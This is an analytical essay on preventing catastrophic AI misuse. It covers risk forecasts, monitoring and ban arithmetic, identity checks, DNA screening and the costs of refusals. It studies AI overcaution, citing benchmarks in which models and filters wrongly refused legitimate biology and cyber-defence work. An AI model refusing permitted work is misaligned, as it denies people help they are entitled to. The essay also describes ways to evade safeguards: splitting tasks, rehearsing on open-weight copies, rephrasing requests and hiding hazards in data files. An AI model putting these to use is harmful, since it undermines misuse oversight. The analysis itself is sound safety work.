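Righetti shows that expected deaths rise much more when both the chance of success and the share of people who try increase than when only one does. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if AI only raised STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 if the only change were that one in a million of them tried each year. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. Refusals could likewise lower both factors if they made an attack look less likely to succeed, because fewer people might then try.

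Estimates of expected deaths also depend on how they treat the largest epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti consulted imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4–1.1 million. Surveys limited to whether an outbreak would pass 100,000 deaths avoid this dependence, but they count an epidemic that kills 200,000 people the same as one that kills 200 million. If safeguards mainly prevented the smaller epidemics, the forecast would overstate the share of expected deaths that safeguards prevent.

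### How far to trust expert judgement

The forecasts rest on very different views of the basic risk. Before they learned the trial results, the middle half of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a large outbreak between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed a lot after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. That may reflect what they learned, but people also tend to move towards a group's view even when the group is wrong.

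Righetti's 11 reviewers gave estimates similar to the model's, with medians of 0.1% a year today and 0.6% in the main AI scenario. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because they had read a draft with the original estimates before giving their own.

Experts have also been wrong in both directions. Most of those surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The forecasters in the later study overestimated how much AI would help novices in a real laboratory. Experts underestimated what AI knew but overestimated how easily people could use that knowledge, so there is no simple way to correct their forecasts of the overall risk.

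The least certain factor is how many people want to cause an epidemic. For comparison, Righetti looked at American cases involving the poison ricin. Public records suggest about one case every three years, but some experts thought more than ten people a year intend to use it. If most such people never become publicly known, studies of known attackers could mislead us about how patient or skilled the whole group is.

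Reviewers disagreed about whether skill and intent go together. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite. Righetti assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates today, partly because they have a better chance of success.

Some of these forecasts are easier to check against real events than others. As Murray and colleagues point out, a predicted tenfold rise in cyber damage is easy to check against actual losses. A forecast that safeguards lower the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% is much harder to check, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely either way. The chance would be about 88% if the safeguards did nothing and 96% if they worked as well as the experts expected.

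## Which safeguards work on determined actors?

A user can try again after a model refuses, and each attempt is another chance to get an answer. If the developer tracks each user's activity, each attempt is also another chance to detect that user. If the chance of detection is 1% per attempt, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of being detected.

Refusals and monitoring also strengthen each other. Suppose someone needs ten answers, and each request carries a 5% chance that the developer notices and bans them permanently. If the model never refuses, they have a 60% chance of getting all ten answers before a ban. If it refuses nine requests in ten at random, they need to send about 100 requests, and their chance drops to 1.5%. Refusals that only slow a determined actor down can therefore greatly reduce the chance of success if the developer is monitoring the attempts.

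### A hundred queries at 5% each

In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a developer could prevent catastrophic misuse even if skilled users could still jailbreak its models. The developer would remove the riskiest biology from its main model's training data and offer a second model with that knowledge only to people who prove their identity, for instance with a passport.

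Several AI monitors would check the second model's traffic. One might read only the answers while another reads a paraphrase of the question, and the developer could choose at random which monitors check a given query. Human specialists would then review the most suspicious queries. The developer would permanently ban anyone they caught planning bioterrorism and report that person to the FBI. It would also ban users for merely attempting a jailbreak.

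Monitors can miss most harmful queries and still catch most attackers. Suppose the specialists can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and each harmful query from a competent attacker has a 5% chance of landing in that group. If an attack takes 100 queries, the chance that they all escape review is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the developer catches 99.4% of attackers before they finish. A 5% detection rate would be far too low for a classifier that has to block each request, but it is enough here because the developer needs to catch only one of the 100 queries.

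### What the 99.4% depends on

The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column relates to Greenblatt and Shlegeris's reply to the objection that one of 200 or more attackers would probably get lucky.

| Assumption | Attackers the developer catches | Average number who get through before it catches a fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries, each with a 5% risk of detection | 99.4% | 0.02 |
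| Reviewers recognise only half of the harmful queries they read | 92% | 0.3 |
| An attack takes ten queries | 40% | 6 |
| Half of attackers can always evade the monitors; the rest run a 10% risk per query | 50% | 4 |
| The monitors catch 5% of attackers at once and never notice the others | 5% | 76 |

With 200 attackers and the original assumptions, about 1.2 would get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. The company responds to this risk by tightening access as cases appear. If the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company either shuts down the biology model or makes the monitoring much more reliable.

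This is a good reply under the original assumptions. The developer would catch about 168 attackers for each one it missed, so it would almost certainly reach its fourth case before anyone got through. Two hundred attackers is also a lot, since Righetti's estimates imply about five serious attempts a year with advanced AI. The chance that at least one of those five gets through is 3%.

Responding to caught attackers works much less well if the developer catches only a small share of them, because it then has few cases to respond to. If an attack takes ten queries, six attackers would get through on average before the developer caught its fourth.

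Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that a biological attack would take hundreds or possibly thousands of queries. They acknowledge that one to 30 very good answers might be enough, but doubt that such answers would help much. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that a few queries could be dangerous once models surpass human experts. This objection is more serious now. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and people can now give a model a whole project in one message. To catch 99.4% of attackers who need only ten queries, monitors would have to detect each harmful query 40% of the time.

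Long projects still leave a record, even if the user types very little. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If monitors check each step of an agent's work, the relevant number is how many steps the attack takes.

The weakest assumption is that queries are independent. An average detection rate of 5% could mean that every query has a 5% chance of being caught, or that one attacker in 20 is careless and the others have a trick that works every time. Using several different monitors makes a universal trick harder to find, and the threat of a ban makes it risky to practise on the real system. But an attacker could build a copy of the system from open-weight models and practise on that. People who can do this are probably among the most skilled, so monitoring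 could still miss the users who would do the most harm.

Human review can fail too. If a biology service received a million queries a day, specialists would read 1,000 of them, and nearly all of those would be harmless. Many of the harmful queries would look like ordinary research. Anthropic investigated five biology projects in detail for its September report and still did not claim that anyone meant harm.

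### Why cybercrime is different

A biological attack might need only a few hundred queries to cause a catastrophe. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected AI to help cybercrime mainly by making hackers' labour cheaper. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model would have to do a lot of work to add much to the total damage. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested that a developer could keep the damage below $100 million by keeping criminal queries below 100,000, which implies an average of $1,000 of damage per query. The developer could miss many criminals and still meet that target.

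A developer can't easily move hacking ability into a separate model, because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Asking every customer for a passport may also be impractical. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest having people review the most suspicious queries, perhaps 0.01% of them all, and estimate the total damage from those queries. The developer would require identification only if the damage passed some threshold.

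The contrast with biology is weaker now that AI agents can carry out much of an attack themselves. In the thefts that Anthropic linked to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, one intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A review completed the next day would have been too late. Catching criminals after a few attacks is still worthwhile when each attack does only moderate damage. But a worm like NotPetya is closer to the biological case, because one release could cause billions of dollars of damage.

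### The case for robust models

The Redwood essay began as a comment on a December 2023 post by Aidan O'Gara, who argued that adversarial robustness (resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks) could help prevent catastrophic misuse. O'Gara expected progress to be hard, because after a decade of research and thousands of papers, the best defences for a simple image classifier still failed on about three inputs in ten, even against a limited attack. But a defence that stops only some attackers is valuable, because most people can't invent a new attack and real attackers have limited resources.

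O'Gara liked the monitoring plan but pointed out that its monitors are AI systems, which people can also attack. The alternative is to have humans read everything, and O'Gara estimated the cost for a customer who pays $20 a month and sends ten queries a day. If a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each query, review costs $6.25 a month at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour. Monitors that could reliably discard 99% of queries as safe would cut this cost by 99%.

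Greenblatt agreed that more robustness would help considerably and disputed only the claim that the plan needed more than models had at the time. O'Gara seems right that the plan depends on robustness to some degree, since a trick that fools every monitor every time is a failure of robustness. But building a monitor that catches 5% of a skilled attacker's queries is much easier than building a model that refuses nearly all of them.

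### Bans and replacement accounts

O'Gara also noted that nobody had publicly tested a defence of this kind. Developers have since adopted many parts of it, with mixed results for bans.

How well a ban works depends on how hard it is to get a new account. With a 5% risk of detection per query, someone who needs 100 answers would lose about five accounts. If replacing an account takes a day, monitoring delays the project by about five days. If attackers can't get another account after the first ban, the same monitoring stops 99.4% of them before they get all 100 answers.

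Well-organised users quickly replace banned accounts. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, and Alibaba soon moved its traffic to a second pool. The operator of the platform used by the chikungunya researchers regained access within days. A lone attacker would probably find it harder to replace accounts, although resellers offer much the same service to anyone who pays.

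*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the help the model could give and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. Still, the figures give no evidence that bans were driving the most dangerous users away, and the study doesn't report how many of them came back.

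A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. If the same is true of users Anthropic didn't catch, the most dangerous hackers may not be the most skilled, and so may not be the hardest to stop. High-risk users stood out by the kind of work they gave the model, especially moving between computers inside a victim's network.

Monitoring over time is better suited to finding such patterns than a filter that checks one request at a time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that users can get past filters by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Several of the weapons developers Anthropic banned divided their work between sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. An AI developer can link these sessions only if it keeps records. Some business customers use services that retain no data,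 and the chikungunya platform sent its traffic through one such service to hide what its users were asking.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks make bans harder to evade and let a developer relax its refusals for people it trusts. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting emphasis from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and in April announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams. The most trusted users could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often.

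Individual members must show government identification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device. Attackers have often used stolen keys, so this is a sensible precaution that should make a verified person's account much harder to take over.

Developers are also moving towards vetted access in biology. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, only through a trusted-access programme, which it opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that Fable models will continue to block professional biology, and that the company is working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for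 vetted life scientists. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants. After the five biology cases, it concluded that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably tell a technical user's intent.

Identity checks stop outsiders better than insiders. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001 would probably have passed any check of his credentials. In the earlier illustration based on Righetti's groups, biology PhDs accounted for between 10% and 92% of the added harm, depending on how destructive their attacks were. A programme that admitted only these experts would remove most of the risk if their share were 10%, but very little if it were 92%, unless monitoring or the fear of prosecution stopped the dangerous ones.

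No one seems to have published an estimate of how much misuse any of these programmes has prevented. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives the number of defenders the company plans to admit, but not how many applicants it rejected or how many verified users turned out to be malicious.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A developer can also pass a suspicious request to a less capable model. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and can send risky hacking requests from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, but its quality is limited by the weaker model's abilities.

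Redirecting suspicious queries burdens legitimate users less than refusing or banning them, so a developer can do it more often. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest, for example, that a developer might review the most suspicious 0.2% of queries and block or redirect the most suspicious 2%. But a user who notices the switch can work out what triggers it and adjust, just as they could after a flat refusal. The Frontier Model Forum mentions an experimental alternative in which the developer secretly slows down a suspicious user or gives them worse answers. Users would find it harder to work out what triggers this, but it could seriously mislead an honest researcher who was flagged by mistake.

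The published figures measure convenience for users better than protection against misuse. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much misuse it prevents.

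The best evidence of protection is the case of the bird flu researcher. The classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But this is a single case, and weaker models keep improving. Opus 5, which now answers the requests that Fable 5 can't, drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses in about an hour.

Staged release limits a new model to a small group at first and widens access later. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Staged release gives defenders a head start and lets the developer watch a few users closely, but the head start can be short. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the restricted Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks after about five months.

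### Protection outside the model

Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical. That may be too pessimistic about long projects on a well-monitored model, but it is right about anyone who can do the same work with an open-weight model. Stopping those people requires safeguards at a later step of the attack.

For biological weapons, that step could be buying DNA. Many companies make DNA to order, and some check each order against databases of dangerous sequences and verify that the customer is legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a critical chokepoint, because an attacker has to turn a digital design into physical material.

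Suppose 60 of 100 determined actors use an open-weight model and 40 use a closed one. Safeguards that stop 90% of those using the closed model leave 64 attackers. DNA screening that stops half of all 100 leaves 50, and the two together leave 32. Screening stops more people in this example, despite being much less reliable, because it also applies to the 60 who use the open-weight model. Screening was also part of the package that experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected to remove most of the added risk.

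Screening also has gaps. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that the law did not require it and that some suppliers did not screen their orders. A patient attacker can look for one of those suppliers, much as a blocked user looks for a model that doesn't refuse. The databases used for screening may also miss dangerous sequences. No good public estimate exists of the share of determined attackers that screening would stop, so the 50% in the example could be much too high or too low.

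In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to fix software flaws before attackers use them. A fix protects a computer against everyone who would have exploited that flaw, whichever model they use. OpenAI said in April 2026 that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws since its recent launch. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, because many of those flaws might never have attracted an attacker, and a fix protects only the computers on which somebody installs it.

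## Is a high refusal rate a sensible target?

Refusals alone probably do less than monitoring or DNA screening to stop determined actors, and they turn away legitimate users. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much developers should rely on refusals.

### Locked doors and motivated attackers

One side would rather train models to do what users ask and prevent catastrophic misuse by other means, such as removing models' dangerous knowledge, using classifiers, and limiting who can use the strongest models. On this view, refusals hardly hinder the motivated people who pose most of the catastrophic risk. The misuse that refusals do prevent is mostly minor, and this side would accept it in exchange for AI that serves people with very different tastes and goals.

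People who defend high refusal rates compare refusals to a locked front door. A determined burglar can break a window, but locks still prevent a lot of burglary. Most people who want to do harm, including most who attempt mass killings, make little effort.

Both sides accept that neither refusals nor classifiers will stop someone who is motivated enough. They disagree partly because one side is considering only catastrophes and the other all harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary misuse would do $10 billion of damage a year, and that refusals prevent 90% of that damage but only 10% of the catastrophic risk. If AI adds a 0.01% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $25 trillion, refusals remove 74% of the total expected harm. If it adds a 0.1% chance, they remove 33%. So people who agree about which users give up after a refusal can still disagree about whether refusals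 prevent most of the harm, if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

The comparison with a lock works well for ordinary misuse. Counting the burglaries a lock prevents is a fair way to judge it, because few burglaries do thousands of times as much harm as a typical one. Harm from AI misuse may well vary that much, as in the earlier example of ten determined actors among a thousand malicious users.

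The two sides would still partly disagree even if both were asking about catastrophes. If would-be mass killers are mostly lazy and incompetent, as John Mueller's case studies suggest, refusal training works against many of them too. The sides also weigh ordinary harm against the benefits of an obedient model differently, and more data wouldn't settle that difference.

They also disagree about open-weight models. Someone who runs such a model can leave out a classifier, whereas removing trained refusals takes some work. This favours refusal training, but only weakly, because many copies without refusals are already available.

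### The cost to legitimate users

Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a policy refuses 95% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of every 100,000 requests, it refuses an average of 0.95 malicious ones and 5,000 legitimate ones. That is about 5,300 legitimate requests refused for each malicious one.

If each wrong refusal costs the user $1 in lost time, refusing a malicious request has to prevent more than $5,300 of harm on average to be worth it. In general, the harm prevented has to exceed

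c × (1 − π) × f / (π × t)

where c is the cost of a wrong refusal, π is the share of requests that are malicious, f is the share of legitimate requests refused and t is the share of malicious requests refused. A refusal prevents nothing if the user then gets the same help by rephrasing the request or switching models. If half of malicious users do that, the harm at stake in each request has to be twice as large.

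| Share of requests that are malicious | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Legitimate requests refused per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 5% | 5,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 530 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 53 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100% | 100% | 1 million |

If each wrong refusal costs $1, the last column also shows how many dollars of harm each refusal of a malicious request must prevent to be worthwhile. Refusing to write a scam message that would have earned the scammer $100 is not worthwhile in the first row, but it is in the third, where the policy applies only to a topic that attracts many more malicious users.

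Refusing catastrophic requests can be worth the wrong refusals it causes because so much is at stake, though such requests are also far rarer. Righetti's median estimates imply that advanced AI without safeguards would add about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills around 2.5 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, that is about $210 billion of expected harm a year. If people send AI models a trillion requests a year, a policy that wrongly refuses 5% of them would cost $50 billion at $1 per wrong refusal, so it would be worthwhile only if it removed at least 24% of the added risk. If the policy applied only to biology, and biology made up 1% of requests, it would cost $5 billion even at $10 per wrong refusal and would need to remove only about 2.4% of the risk.

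Refusals in biology can therefore be well worth having even if most determined actors get past them, but they may still leave nearly all of the catastrophic risk in place.

The test is harder to pass for the last few points of a refusal rate. If refusing 99% of malicious requests instead of 95% meant refusing 15% of legitimate ones instead of 5%, the model would turn away 250,000 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one. Models tend to show this trade-off. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, cites an earlier comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful prompts also wrongly rejected more harmless ones. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, as *BioTIER* also cites work in which extra training on structured reasoning reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe.

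Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell call this problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They argue that restricting what an AI system can do, or who can use it, may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They think such restrictions are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. The calculation above supports the last two conditions. Restricting help with a pandemic pathogen seems to meet all three. Personalised scam emails, another of their examples, are harder to target because they can look much like ordinary marketing. Banks and email providers can also block some of the harm later.

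### Routine biology and hidden hazards

Legitimate biologists can lose a lot of help to refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents tell ordinary research from dangerous work. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published studies and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional requests with a hidden hazard. In one routine task, the agent has to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. In one red-team task, the user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file shows that it is toxic.

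The researchers tested 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that lets it use files and tools, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous red-team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks. Configurations that refused more of the red-team tasks also tended to refuse more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates.

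Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters, not the models. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen", which appeared in the routine tasks but were mostly absent from the red-team tasks.

When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. This small improvement is based on few cases because the filters still blocked so many requests.

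To make filtering difficult, the benchmark uses harmless tasks that sound dangerous and dangerous tasks that sound harmless. Its rates therefore don't show how often a working biologist gets refused or how often a real attacker gets through. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal model would accept every routine task, because some of that research could be misused. But a determined attacker trained in biology would probably try to make a request look routine, so these are the right tasks for testing whether refusals would stop them. On this evidence, a very strict system could block most of an honest virologist's work and still help someone who hides the hazard in a data file.

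Models sometimes recognise a hidden purpose. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which measures what AI agents can do in biology, includes a task about getting around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The prompt concealed the aim, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time. Both Claude models also refused more than half the time on a task about designing DNA fragments, but refusals were rare on a task about programming a laboratory robot. The consistent refusals on the first task are encouraging, but a hidden purpose may be easier to infer from a request about evading checks than from a protein sequence.

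### Refusals to cyber defenders

In cybersecurity, wrong refusals can add to the risk, because defenders have to study the same malware and software flaws that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

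| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. They refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers removed the statements from the requests that had them, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

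Campbell and colleagues describe this as a failure to take authorisation into account. It frustrates honest defenders, but anyone can type that they have permission, and a model that complied on that basis would be very easy to misuse. Vetted access programmes work better because they check whether the claim is true.

The models in the study refused 50% of requests that had both attack-related words and a statement of authorisation, but this is weak evidence because the other published rates imply that only about ten requests had both. The study also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. Refusal rates for the three models tested were 19.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 10.2% (GPT-4o) and 6.6% (Llama 3.3). These models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better or worse.

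Even a low rate of wrong refusals could matter if the refused requests are important. Suppose one wrong refusal in 10,000 led to a break-in costing $100,000. That would add $10 to the average cost of a wrong refusal. In the first row of the earlier table, refusing a malicious request would then have to prevent about $58,000 of harm to break even, instead of $5,300. A human defender can often rephrase the request, but an AI agent defending a network by itself may fail at that step. Attackers who use an open-weight model without refusals don't have this problem.

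### Rules that weigh harm against benefit

Developers' written rules already weigh harms against benefits rather than having a model refuse as much as possible. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best policy for the whole group. Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one person in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

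Under the one-in-a-million rule (the last row of the earlier table), refusing everyone is worth it if stopping the one malicious user prevents more than a million times the harm of refusing one legitimate user. At $1 per wrong refusal, that means preventing more than $1 million of harm. For an epidemic that would cost $25 trillion, refusing everyone would be justified if stopping the malicious user lowered the chance of the epidemic by more than one in 25 million. Few kinds of request involve that much harm, so the rule should produce many refusals on a few topics and hardly any elsewhere. An average refusal rate across all topics wouldn't show whether a model follows the rule.

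When OpenAI introduced safe-completion, a new training method, with GPT-5, it also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The test is now "meaningful facilitation", or whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Yuan and colleagues explain that the model can answer in full, give only general information, or refuse and suggest something safer. For instance, it may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but it should refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

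OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one of which used the new method. On openly malicious prompts, that version's safe answers were more than a point more helpful on a four-point scale, often because it offered an alternative instead of flatly refusing. A developer that counted only flat refusals would have seen its refusal rate fall while safety stayed about the same.

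The new training can't fully reflect how much harms vary in severity, because any severe violation can get a reward of zero. It could penalise instructions for a pipe bomb and for a pandemic pathogen equally, even though the pathogen could do a million times as much harm. The developer has to account for that difference in another way, such as training on more biology prompts or adding a classifier.

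Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rules that make the weighing explicit. They note that a small fraction of cyberattacks cause a disproportionate share of the harm, and ask a developer to rate each request in five ways:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by answering
- how much harm the attack could do
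- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer could help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

The first three ratings estimate the harm a refusal could prevent, and the last two estimate what would be lost by refusing. Expertise affects both estimates, because an answer that replaces years of training helps unskilled attackers and unskilled defenders.

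The ratings don't depend on what users say about their intentions. In one test, three leading models refused to steal credentials and delete the logs when the request began with an openly malicious statement, but complied when the same request began differently. Under the framework, both versions would get the same ratings. A request to check code for common security flaws would rate low on the share of an attack it covers. It would rate higher if it also asked the model to write an attack that uses those flaws, and higher still if it asked the model to find targets and run the attack.

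This is a better basis for refusals than a list of banned topics, and it should be harder to get around with a cover story. But, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't catch an attack split into steps that each look minor, so a developer also needs safeguards that analyze requests together. The framework also has no factor for persistence, so a developer can use it to decide which requests a model should refuse, but not to estimate how long those refusals will hold up against someone who keeps trying.

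### What to aim for instead

A refusal rate is still useful as a check. If a new model refused 90% of openly malicious requests and the previous one refused 99%, the developer should want to know why. But the refusal rate is a poor target because the easiest way to raise it is to refuse more of everything.

One improvement is to penalize refusals of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses Youden's J to measure how well models separate levels of risk in biology prompts. In its usual form, J is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones scores 0.39, while one that refuses 95% and 5% scores 0.90.

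J gives equal weight to a percentage point of either kind of error. If one request in 100,000 is malicious and a wrong refusal costs $1, equal weighting is right only when refusing a malicious request prevents about $100,000 of harm. If it prevents more than about $1.4 million, the stricter of those two models is better, despite its much lower J. A developer should therefore weight each refusal by the harm it could prevent, and set different targets for different topics.

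A harm-weighted refusal rate has the same weakness as any measure based on requests, because a determined actor can make hundreds of them. Developers could instead set a target for the resources needed to evade their safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), developers already consider how easy safeguards are to circumvent, and test them individually and in combination. A developer could choose the best-resourced attacker it thinks plausible, such as five trained people with a year and $100,000, and hire a red team with the same resources.

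The uplift model can help set this target. In the earlier invented example, safeguards would have to delay an attack by six months to remove all the uplift. Experts broke well-protected models in six or seven hours, so today's safeguards would fall far short even if an attacker had to repeat the work every month.

Aiming to make refusals take a lot of effort to evade would push developers to work on the people refusals are now worst at stopping. But the measured effort depends heavily on which attacker the developer considers plausible. No safeguard is likely to withstand a major intelligence agency for months, and a target based on a lone novice would be too easy to meet. A developer could also meet the target by blocking all biology questions, so it needs a separate limit on wrong refusals. And because people share jailbreaks, the developer has to keep measuring the effort after release.

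A cap on residual risk, like the one in AISI's example safety case, comes closest to what matters. On Righetti's median, AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Capping that increase at 0.1 points would require safeguards to remove about 88% of it, and capping it at 0.01 points would require almost 99%. A model too weak to add 0.1 points would meet the first cap without any refusals. A developer with a stronger model could choose the mix of monitoring, identity checks and refusals that met the cap with the least burden on legitimate users.

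Nobody can measure the risk directly. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with advanced AI is 0.15% to 13%. At the top of that range, safeguards would have to remove more than 99% of the added risk to meet the 0.1-point cap, and at the bottom they might not be needed. A company that chooses its own estimates could probably justify almost any release, so outsiders would have to review those estimates.

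A cap for each company could also fail to limit the total. If ten companies each added 0.1 percentage points of risk, the total would be about one percentage point. Counting only the risk a company adds to what is already available doesn't solve this. If five companies offered equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each could truthfully argue that its model added almost nothing, because an attacker could use one of the other four. A cap would have to cover all of them together, which requires an agreement among the companies or a regulator with authority over them.
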